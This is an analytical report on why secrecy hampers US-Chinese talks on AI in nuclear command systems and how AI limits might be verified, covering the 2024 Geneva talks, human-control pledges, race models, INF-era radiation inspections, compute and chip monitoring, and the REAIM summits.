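AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems is hard to inspect without exposing military secrets. The software may closely resemble a commercial product, and it runs on computers in some of a state's most secret buildings. To confirm that a model only sorted warning data and could not send a launch order, an inspector would have to trace its connections to the rest of the system. An enemy could use the same information to plan a cyberattack. Unless technical methods can restrict what inspectors see, a state might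 reasonably refuse such an inspection even if it were complying with the limits.

The trade-off does not explain every refusal. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the US National Security Council, suggests in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that in calmer times nuclear-armed states might agree not to threaten one another's missile submarines. But he thinks the United States would not want to give up better ways of finding them, because it might try to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a war. In that case the obstacle is the wish to keep an advantage, which even inspections that revealed no secrets would not remove.

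Coe and Vaynman respond to such arguments by saying that even a state seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. This is less convincing for AI than for missiles, because companies develop much of the technology for profit, and a limit could therefore reduce a country's income as well as its military spending.

### Negotiating without describing the subject

Vaddi says that to put promises about human control into practice, governments would have to understand how each other's armed forces are adopting AI, which is "obviously a well-kept secret". Without that knowledge, they do not even share a vocabulary. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in China the term NC3 refers mainly to the software and applications in technical command systems, while the American definition also covers the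 infrastructure used to watch for threats, plan, make decisions and direct forces. A ban on "AI in NC3" could therefore apply to an American planning tool but not to a similar Chinese one.

"Human control" is also hard to define without revealing secrets. It may mean a human "in the loop", or only one "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can step in. A precise definition would have to state at which step someone must act, so a government would have to reveal what the steps are. With a vague term, both sides can accept the principle without revealing anything. Vaddi considers it a win that the American and Chinese accounts of the presidents' 2024 meeting contained the same sentence on human control, but he would not call it an agreement.

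Some negotiators may not know their own side's secrets. The United States protects many clandestine capabilities through special access programmes, which are open to a limited number of people. Green and Long write that very few officials have a full picture of what the country and its adversaries can do, and that those few are usually senior and very busy. Even in classified war games, many players must trust that a secret weapon exists and will work, which one participant compared to "magic pixie dust". A diplomat without this knowledge cannot tell whether a proposed limit would ban something their own military depends on, and so has good reason to keep the wording loose.

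### Geneva, May 2024

The first talks between the American and Chinese governments on AI took place in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that they lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led officials from China's science, industry and economic planning ministries, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

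Neither the American nor the Chinese government's account of their talks on AI mentions a defence ministry. The American account is the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese account. If the lists of participants are complete, nobody from the institutions that operate nuclear forces took part.

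The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported that American officials had said beforehand that their policies were not up for negotiation. One of them told reporters that the focus was "how both sides define risk and safety", according to The Washington Post. China did not send its arms control department, which handles negotiations on global AI governance. An analysis in Geopolitechs inferred from this that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with the United States, while the Americans wanted a professional exchange about the dangers of AI.

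During the talks, the US delegation raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese delegation protested against US restrictions on China's AI sector and, according to China-US Focus, tried to get limits on technology transfers reversed. It also wanted the United Nations to lead the governance of AI. Both sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, and described the talks as constructive.

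Later American accounts were harsher. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four people who attended said that the US delegation had arrived with high hopes, and that the Chinese side dismissed its concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in the same article that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Ryan Hass, a former US official who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, called the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He blamed poor preparation, which had left the two sides with different ideas of the agenda and what they could achieve.

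In June 2024 Chhabra disclosed that China did not accept the American policy restricting the use of AI in nuclear launches, according to The Washington Times (2024). By November, Xi had joined Biden in saying that humans should keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. China's public position had changed within months, and neither government had disclosed anything about its command systems.

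The US-Chinese meeting in Geneva is only indirect evidence that secrecy weakens talks, because it ran into trouble over agendas and export controls before anyone had to reveal a military secret. Secrecy probably mattered more because it fed suspicion. Chinese officials could not easily tell whether the Americans sincerely feared runaway AI or were using it as a reason to hold China back, and the United States had tightened its chip controls while asking for the talks.

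### Talks as a source of intelligence

Each side also hoped to learn about the other. The AP reported that American experts thought the Geneva meeting might reveal some of Beijing's thinking. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the South China Morning Post (2024) that a key motive for China to join such discussions was to gain insight and influence.

In July 2026, with new talks planned, former American officials made the same case to their own country. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said talking helps the United States see China's successes and failures in AI. Without it, she warned, Americans would lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

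This may persuade Americans who think the talks are a waste of time, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say less in them. A safety researcher and someone planning an attack could both ask, "How do you stop your models from obeying instructions hidden in a document?", and the answer would help either of them. Chu had left the government and her field was export controls, so her remarks do not show what American delegates were told to find out, but a cautious Chinese official would not need proof of those instructions to say less.

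A government may also keep attending talks that produce no agreement because it hopes to keep learning about the other side. Hass, who has taken part in seven years of unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI, says progress is jagged, with meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by sudden advances.

### What companies keep to themselves

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and could count their own warheads. In the Brookings discussion, David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology points out that AI is largely a private-sector invention, with a lot of help from universities, and that no state has a monopoly on it. He adds that companies are generally not invited to meetings that diplomats call "intergovernmental". The people who know most about the newest systems are therefore usually absent.

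Companies withhold some of their AI models for reasons that include competition and doubts about safety. These models may be more powerful than any the public can use. Unless the companies share the results of internal tests, even their own government may know little about what the models can do. American negotiators would have to learn from the companies what the most capable American AI can do before they could tell China.

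Unreleased models also make the gap between the two countries harder to judge. American testers could run China's GLM-5.2 themselves, but Chinese testers cannot run a model that an American company has not released. Chinese officials who assume the worst may think the United States has a much larger lead than the public tests show. American officials could make the same mistake about any Chinese laboratory that stops publishing its best work.

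### When openness makes a race more dangerous

More openness seems the obvious remedy. World Politics Review's *The Decline of Security Transparency Is Making the World Less Safe* describes how states began to reveal more about their forces after the Cold War to encourage cooperation, but have since returned to secrecy. The history of the atomic bomb shows the harm that ignorance of a rival's progress can do. Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 to warn of a possible German bomb, but said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

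Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, quote Einstein's remark, but their model shows that knowing a rival's strength can also increase the danger. It extends the Armstrong model, in which the team with the highest score always wins, by adding luck. Two states again trade safety for speed, and each state's performance *k* is its capability minus its level of safety. State 1 wins with probability

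e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)),

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.1 has a 55 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 2, 65 per cent if *m* is 6 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20.

Learning a rival's capability has two effects. States that discover they are far apart compete less, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the leader has room to be careful. States that discover they are close cut their precautions to get ahead. When luck matters a lot, cutting precautions adds little to the chance of winning, so the first effect is stronger and openness reduces the risk. In a decisive race, where luck matters little, the second effect can be stronger. With high enmity (0.9) and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, this happens when *m*, which measures decisiveness, exceeds about 6. The race is then safer if each state knows only its own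 capability.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Rivals far apart | Rivals close together |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities secret** | Higher risk: the missile race of the 1950s | Lower risk: South Africa's hidden nuclear programme |
| **Capabilities public** | Lower risk: most states under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Higher risk: the space race after Sputnik |

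During the missile race, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would give up. Americans could not see the real numbers, so they sped up instead. The researchers suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its true capabilities, but that seems too hopeful, because the race continued after the United States learned in 1961 that it was ahead.

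The model covers accidents with a new technology, not deliberate war, and its states cannot negotiate. It therefore shows that disclosure can make a race riskier, but not that disclosure harms talks. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, does include a bargain in which the leader shares other discoveries and the follower promises not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards of being first are high, such a bargain can prevent a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and follower.

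If a lead of a few months in AI could decide the race, the United States and China would be close to the case in which Emery-Xu and colleagues find openness most dangerous. Openness should help, however, if armed forces take years to adopt new models and luck plays a large part. The researchers also find that states take fewer precautions when the risk depends on the loser's precautions as well as the winner's, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This second finding fits nuclear warning software better, since a false alarm on either side could endanger both.

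### The case for deliberate ambiguity

Secrecy can also support deterrence. If France had seen how few supplies Britain had in the early 1930s, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. British officials feared that this would weaken the arrangements that kept the peace. A nuclear-armed state can similarly benefit from doubt. An attacker that does not know how well the other side's decoys work cannot be confident that a first strike would succeed.

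Announcing an offensive capability can be more alarming than hiding it. A state that learned its submarines were no longer safe might put its missiles on higher alert, ready to launch on warning. It has no reason to do this while the capability stays secret. But if the secret leaked during a crisis, the state might raise its alert level when tensions were already high.

States can also reveal what a system does while hiding how it works, an approach Holmes (2020) recommends in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were effective while feeding it false technical details. By 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a partial disclosure can lead a rival to spend money on defences against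 something it only partly understands.

A government that has used disclosures to mislead its rival will struggle to make an honest one believable, which makes later negotiations harder. Secrecy can also limit practice with a weapon, and Holmes points out that a system nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may perform badly. This is a particular danger for AI, because its faults often appear only when many people use it in ways its developers did not expect.

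Secrecy is also easier to justify for some facts than for others. Hiding how software tracks submarines protects a military advantage, while hiding whether a person must approve a nuclear launch usually protects much less and leaves a rival to plan for an automatic response. But a government that fears for its leaders' lives may want an enemy to wonder whether killing them would prevent retaliation, and a published rule on human approval would reduce that doubt.

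## Whether AI limits could be verified without exposing secrets

A government reveals little by announcing that a person must approve every nuclear launch, but its rivals will want to verify the claim. Software gives arms control inspectors far less to examine than missiles do, and they have learned to check missiles without finding out much about the warheads inside.

A missile can be in only one place at a time. Building one takes a factory and months of work, and firing it takes a silo, a submarine or a large truck, so inspectors can get a fair idea of the whole force by counting launchers. But the owner of a computer program can copy it in seconds, keep a different version in another building, and change it an hour after the inspectors leave.

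Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification works because trained experts can check physical measurements against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Some researchers try to predict a model's behavior from the numbers inside it, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

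### Counting neutrons under the INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25. Soviet crews carried the SS-25 in a sealed canister on a truck, and American negotiators feared that a canister might hide an SS-20. However, the SS-20 had three warheads and the SS-25 had one.

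Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, some of which pass through the wall of a canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how the two sides used them:

1. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured the neutrons outside canisters at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark.
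2. In later inspections the Americans measured only the outside of each canister. Soviet officers watched, and both sides recorded and processed the data.
3. If a reading differed from the benchmark by no more than 50 per cent, the missile counted as legal. If it differed by more, the Soviet side had to open the canister.
4. Whatever the readings, the Americans could pick one canister at random and have it opened.

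Suppose the benchmark for one warhead was 100 counts. A reading between 50 and 150 would pass, while three similar warheads might give about 300. The margin could be wide because the readings for one warhead and for three were so far apart.

The detector counted neutrons but did not measure their energy, because both governments worried that energy readings might reveal how the warheads worked. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Detection Technologies* (1993) adds that negotiators thought no gamma-ray detector would be acceptable. Engineers had ideas for blurring the sensitive part of gamma-ray data, but sceptics feared that someone could secretly recover it. An American laboratory later built a gamma-ray detector that could not measure energy. This design gives stronger assurance than a promise to delete the energy data, because the instrument cannot collect that data in the first place.

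According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, from Sandia National Laboratories, this was the only INF check that dealt directly with the nuclear components. Sandia Lab News reports that inspectors later used the same equipment under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

The method relied on a narrow question and on a physical property that the owner could not easily change. Nobody has found such a property for software. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file, can prove that a program has not changed since the last visit, but it cannot show what the program does.

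### Two scales for dual-use technology

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the difference with two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and it determines how closely inspectors need to look. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

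| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects: long-range missiles since the 1970s | Possible with limited inspections or none: warships, tanks |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear energy | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, modern satellites |

A technology can move between these groups. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze in 1964, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections of both, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had become larger and still used open launch pads. The United States dropped its demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

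Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify as they took on more military and commercial work. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American space shuttle. Those talks stalled in 1979, the same year the two governments signed a missile treaty, which suggests that bad relations were not the only obstacle.

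Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies but left AI out because they counted only weapons and the platforms that carry them. They still expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The placement of early-warning software below is inferred from their scales.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | High: silos and mobile launchers look military | Low: few uses |
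| Early-warning software | Low: resembles commercial tracking programs | Narrow task, but it runs beside many other secret systems |
| Large AI models | Very low: one model can do civilian and military work | Very high |

Nuclear energy is the most hopeful precedent for AI. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, yet many states admit inspectors because inspecting the plant reveals little about their armed forces. Inspectors could check warning software in the same way if it ran on separate computers in a separate building, but it connects to the satellites, radars and command posts that a state most wants to protect.

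Vaynman and Volpe's evidence is limited because it relies on their own ratings of the technologies, only five of which fell in the dead zone. They suggest that states regulate observable behaviour instead of the technology itself. That could work for harassment by drones, but not for a ban on automated nuclear launch, since the first visible violation might be a launch.

### Four possible limits

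| Limit | What an inspector could observe | How a violation might escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on automated launch | Crews, written procedures and physical steps that require a person | An automatic route stays switched off until a crisis |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command (NC3) | Lists of software, connections between systems, tests on sample data | An update changes the software after the visit |
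| Limits on training compute | Chips, buildings, electricity use, records of computing work | The work takes place at an undeclared site |
| Limits on deployed military systems | Numbers of vehicles or aircraft, demonstrations of how they behave | New software gives the same machine more autonomy |

A ban on automated launch is the clearest rule, and an inspector could watch a crew carry out a drill. The drill would show that people can take part in a launch, but the system might still be able to launch without them. To rule that out, the inspector would need to trace every connection to the weapon, and this information could help an attacker.

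Limits on AI in nuclear command, control and communications would require even more access, because inspectors would also have to decide which programs count as AI. A state might prefer to voluntarily tell others about major changes without letting anyone check them.

Deployed weapons are easier to count, but counting drones reveals little about their autonomy. A software update may make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

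Computing power is the easiest of the four to observe but the least connected to nuclear launch. A program that classifies missile tracks may need only a few chips, far below any likely limit on large training runs. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cover only work that uses thousands of chips for several months. They also caution that states could verify a technical rule perfectly and still find that it did not address the danger they had in mind.

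### Counting chips and data centres

Limits on compute would replace some inspection of software with inspection of hardware. Because so few companies make the most advanced chips, inspectors could in principle track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, watching what declared chips do, and finding hidden ones. They think the search for hidden chips will fail first as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls. The table uses their estimates of what a facility would look like from outside, with its size measured in Nvidia H100 chips. The training times assume that each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

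| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to perform 10²⁵ operations | Time to perform 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large plant, unusual for a building of this size | 29 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 790 years |

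The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. If a treaty set its limit there, a cluster of 1,000 chips in what looks like an ordinary commercial building could exceed it in less than a year. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would set the limit at 10²⁷, which even 10,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to reach. Another proposal would monitor clusters as small as 16 chips, about 600 times smaller than those that satellites reliably find.

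The figure of 10,000 chips comes from one study, in which a program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every facility above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a state trying to hide its chips might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 of them, though Koopmanschap and Barten think 100,000 would be difficult.

Sales records provide another check. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million with no known owner. They would still have to find the buildings that house the chips, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of the chips.

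A chip's response time could also help verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive, but rates requiring owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice as relatively invasive. It recommends testing such tools on American export controls before using them in treaties. China might hesitate to accept equipment that the United States first developed to deny it chips.

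### Checking what declared chips do

After inspectors locate the chips, they need to find out how the chips are being used. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a kind of agreement under which chip owners could run existing models but not train large new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds the goal of confirming that safety test results are authentic, since a state could otherwise submit a harmless model for testing and use a different one.

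Electricity use is a rough sign of AI training, since large training runs draw high, steady power, but so do climate models and other heavy computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software using several such signals has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. If the software wrongly flagged 5 per cent of permitted jobs, it would raise 50 false alarms for every 1,000 of them. Nobody has systematically tested the software against owners who try to disguise their work.

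Training records would offer better evidence. A developer regularly saves copies of the model during training and notes which data it used between copies. An inspector then reruns a few randomly chosen segments of the training and checks that each one produces the next saved copy. Rerunning 1 per cent of the training would take about 1 per cent of the original computing, but the inspector would need access to the model and its data. The inspector also could not use these records to detect a training run that the developer never declared.

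To catch undeclared work on known chips, inspectors would have to account for all the chips' computing time. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to do this: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. They also list whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. States could introduce these human methods sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

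Another proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), would put a device on the link between a data centre and the outside world to record traffic for later checks. Owners could install it without replacing their chips, but the design is still schematic.

Nvidia's H100 chip already contains counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from changing the total. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to put into wide use. A programme that began at the end of 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

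### Inspections that answer only yes or no

Inspections that revealed only whether a state was complying would avoid the trade-off between transparency and security. The INF rule came close to this by testing only whether each reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark, though both sides also kept the underlying data.

The two states could verify limits on AI with a small computing cluster that both had inspected and neither could enter alone. The owner would load a model, and the cluster would check that its digital fingerprint matched that of the model in use. The cluster would then run agreed tests, report "pass" or "fail", and erase everything else. A test might check whether a warning program ever sends an order to a launch system, without revealing which sensors the program uses.

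Even yes-or-no answers can reveal secrets if there are enough of them. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰). If inspectors could choose their own test data, they might work out the faintest missile signal that a warning system can detect. A treaty would therefore have to set the questions in advance and limit how often inspectors could ask them.

The owner would also have to trust that the cluster had erased the rest. The same fear was an argument against gamma-ray detectors in the INF negotiations, and it is harder to dispel with a computer that has to read the whole model to test it. The inspector, meanwhile, would worry that a model may pass every agreed test and still behave differently on other data. Even if the model's fingerprint matched, the inspector would still need to confirm that the military was using that model.

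Mathematical techniques called zero-knowledge proofs can show that a statement is true without revealing why, but they require too much computing for large training runs. Some chips can already process data in a protected area that even their owner cannot read, but according to Ansari, the version for AI chips does not yet work across the many chips that a large training run requires.

The table shows Ansari's ratings, except for the assessment of whistleblower programmes, which comes from Baker and colleagues. "Near-term" means that a tool needs more engineering but no fundamental research.

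| Tool | Maturity in 2025–26 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection of data centres | Usable now | Takes many people and cannot be continuous |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to introduce | Uncertain effect |
| Registry of chips | Near-term | Misses chips already in unknown hands |
| Location checks by signal delay | Near-term | An owner might build equipment to fake a location |
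| Repeatable training records | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Protected computing for yes-or-no tests | Needs research | Does not yet cover large clusters |
| Training runs that need several governments' approval | Speculative | No prototype or agreed way to manage the keys |

Ansari concludes that the verification tools treaties need most are the least developed. As in nuclear inspections, it may be enough for tampering to leave evidence, and he does not think the tools have to be impossible to defeat.

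### How growth in compute shortens an agreement

Verification also has to work quickly enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause development of more capable AI when one is six months behind the other. If the follower cheats while the leader waits, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn from the leader's new work as the gap closes.

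During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a secret programme that starts later in the pause has more compute and catches up faster. The leader therefore has less time to discover the violation and restart its own programme.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, but if the other side finds out in time, both return to the race. If the chance of discovery is *q*, cheating does not pay when

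2.5 ≥ 1 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

If inspectors discover violations at an average rate of *m* a month, their chance of finding one within the *w* months the follower needs to catch up is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32 per cent, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the time available doubles the monitoring required. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This limits *m* to about 0.056, so the agreement fails if the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months.

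| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Discovery rate needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs (racing = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

In this example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement until month 18.9. Other assumptions change the date considerably:

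| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries also carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The response takes one month to organise | 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never |

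The last row suggests that closer rivals, such as the United States and China, need better monitoring before they can begin an agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, even these two countries could start one. A limit on new chips would also help, because in the model growing compute shortens the time to respond.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and leaves out the harm from any secrets that inspections might expose. If that harm equalled the cost of monitoring, the total would double and the agreement would never start. With a 32 per cent chance of discovery, a country that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68 per cent of the time.

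### Can partial verification deter cheating?

Sceptics can point to the unfinished tools, the unknown chips and the secrecy of nuclear command. They can also argue that political obstacles would remain even if the technology worked. Koopmanschap and Barten do not address how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Many states would also reject chips that a foreign government could switch off.

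Inspectors may also struggle to keep up with the technology. Allison and Herzog (2025) observe in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that tools for detecting secret nuclear programmes have tended to improve in bursts after crises. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991, and its discovery led to stronger inspection powers. Agencies can also take years to adopt promising software. These examples concern nuclear materials, but an agency responsible for AI would probably face similar delays with a technology that changes faster.

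The reply is that verification only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. Several weak methods together may be enough. If three methods each have a 15 per cent chance of finding a violation and fail independently, their combined chance is about 39 per cent, above the 32 per cent in Gan's example. But a well-hidden building with a loyal staff might defeat satellites, whistleblowers and interviews at once.

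The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what a successful violation would be worth. If Gan's payoff for unanswered cheating fell from 3.2 to 2.6, a 6 per cent chance of discovery would be enough, but if it rose to 10, the chance would have to be 83 per cent. Large violations are therefore more tempting, and partial verification can deter them only if they are also much easier to find.

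Limits on training compute may be verifiable without exposing secrets. A hundred hidden chips would be almost impossible to find, but they would need centuries to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations. With 100,000 chips, a developer could exceed it in about ten months, but that many would be difficult to hide. This argument weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

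In nuclear command software, the danger of a change doesn't depend on its size, since a small one could remove a person from the launch process. But a state has less reason to violate a ban by building an automatic launch system in secret, because a secret system deters nobody. Some governments might still want one to guarantee retaliation, and inspections would have little chance of finding it.

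## What governments have discussed and agreed

Since 2022, governments have made many promises about AI and nuclear weapons, but none allows inspections by another state. Some concern who decides on a nuclear launch. Others, including most of what the United States and China announced in 2026, are only promises to hold more talks.

### Pledges of human control

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, recommended that nuclear-armed states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It also recommended that the United States hold talks with Russia and with China on how AI affects crises.

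The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control over nuclear weapons use from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. These include the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, which the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear powers. The other two are India and Pakistan. The list has no statement from North Korea or Israel.

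| State | Where it made the pledge | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times |
| United States, Britain and France | Joint paper for the NPT conference, August 2022 | Human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | People bear "ultimate responsibility"; "all relevant weapons systems" stay under human control |
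| India | Conference on Disarmament, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| United States | Report for the NPT conference, May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions |
| Russia | Report for the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" |
| Pakistan | Comment on a UN resolution on military AI | Supports "meaningful human control" and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

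The pledges differ most in how much of the launch process they cover. The 2022 joint paper covers "informing" a decision as well as carrying it out, so a person would have to help prepare the information about an attack that a leader receives. India's pledge covers only decisions. China's refers to weapons systems in general, not specifically to nuclear ones. Russia's would allow considerable automation, because human judgement can be decisive without being part of every step.

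Russia also objects to terms that other governments would want in an agreement. In its comment on the UN resolution, it called human control of weapons that use AI "an important constraint", but it opposed putting "meaningful human control" and several similar terms into international agreements because international law does not define them clearly. Pakistan supports the phrase "meaningful human control". Russia is right that the term is vague, but secrecy about launch procedures makes it hard for governments to agree on a precise one.

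The May 2026 report removed most doubt that President Trump's administration would keep the pledge made by the previous American government. The new wording omits "all actions", so a government might argue that it requires only one person somewhere in the process. The Arms Control Association treats it as the same policy, which is probably what the administration intended.

Congress has endorsed a narrower version of the administration's position. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 declares that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the President's decisions on nuclear use, but it does not mention informing those decisions. If software assembled the whole picture of an attack and officers carried out the President's order by hand, the process would satisfy Congress's wording but not the administration's.

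The term "in the loop" doesn't settle the matter either. The US Defense Department's 2012 definition requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. That works for a drone or a missile battery, but it is of little use for a program that sorts radar tracks and never engages a target.

None of these pledges is binding, and no outsider can check whether a state keeps its own.

### Three summits on military AI

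Governments have used the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) to try to turn such pledges into common principles. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023. The organisers did not invite Russia, but more than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" on responsible use.

The United States published its own draft political declaration at that summit, including a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2023, it released a revised version without that sentence for other governments to endorse.

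The "Blueprint for Action" from the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, calls it "especially crucial" to keep human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Washington, London and Paris had used the same wording in 2022. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* reported that 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the nonbinding document. China attended but did not sign. Russia was again not invited, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Among nuclear-armed states, the Arms Control Association records endorsements from the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

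The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and ended on the day New START expired. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its 20 principles, which covered matters such as human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessment and testing. That was about 41 per cent of those attending, down from 60 per cent. The United States, which has the most advanced AI and had previously supported the summits, declined to sign, as did China.

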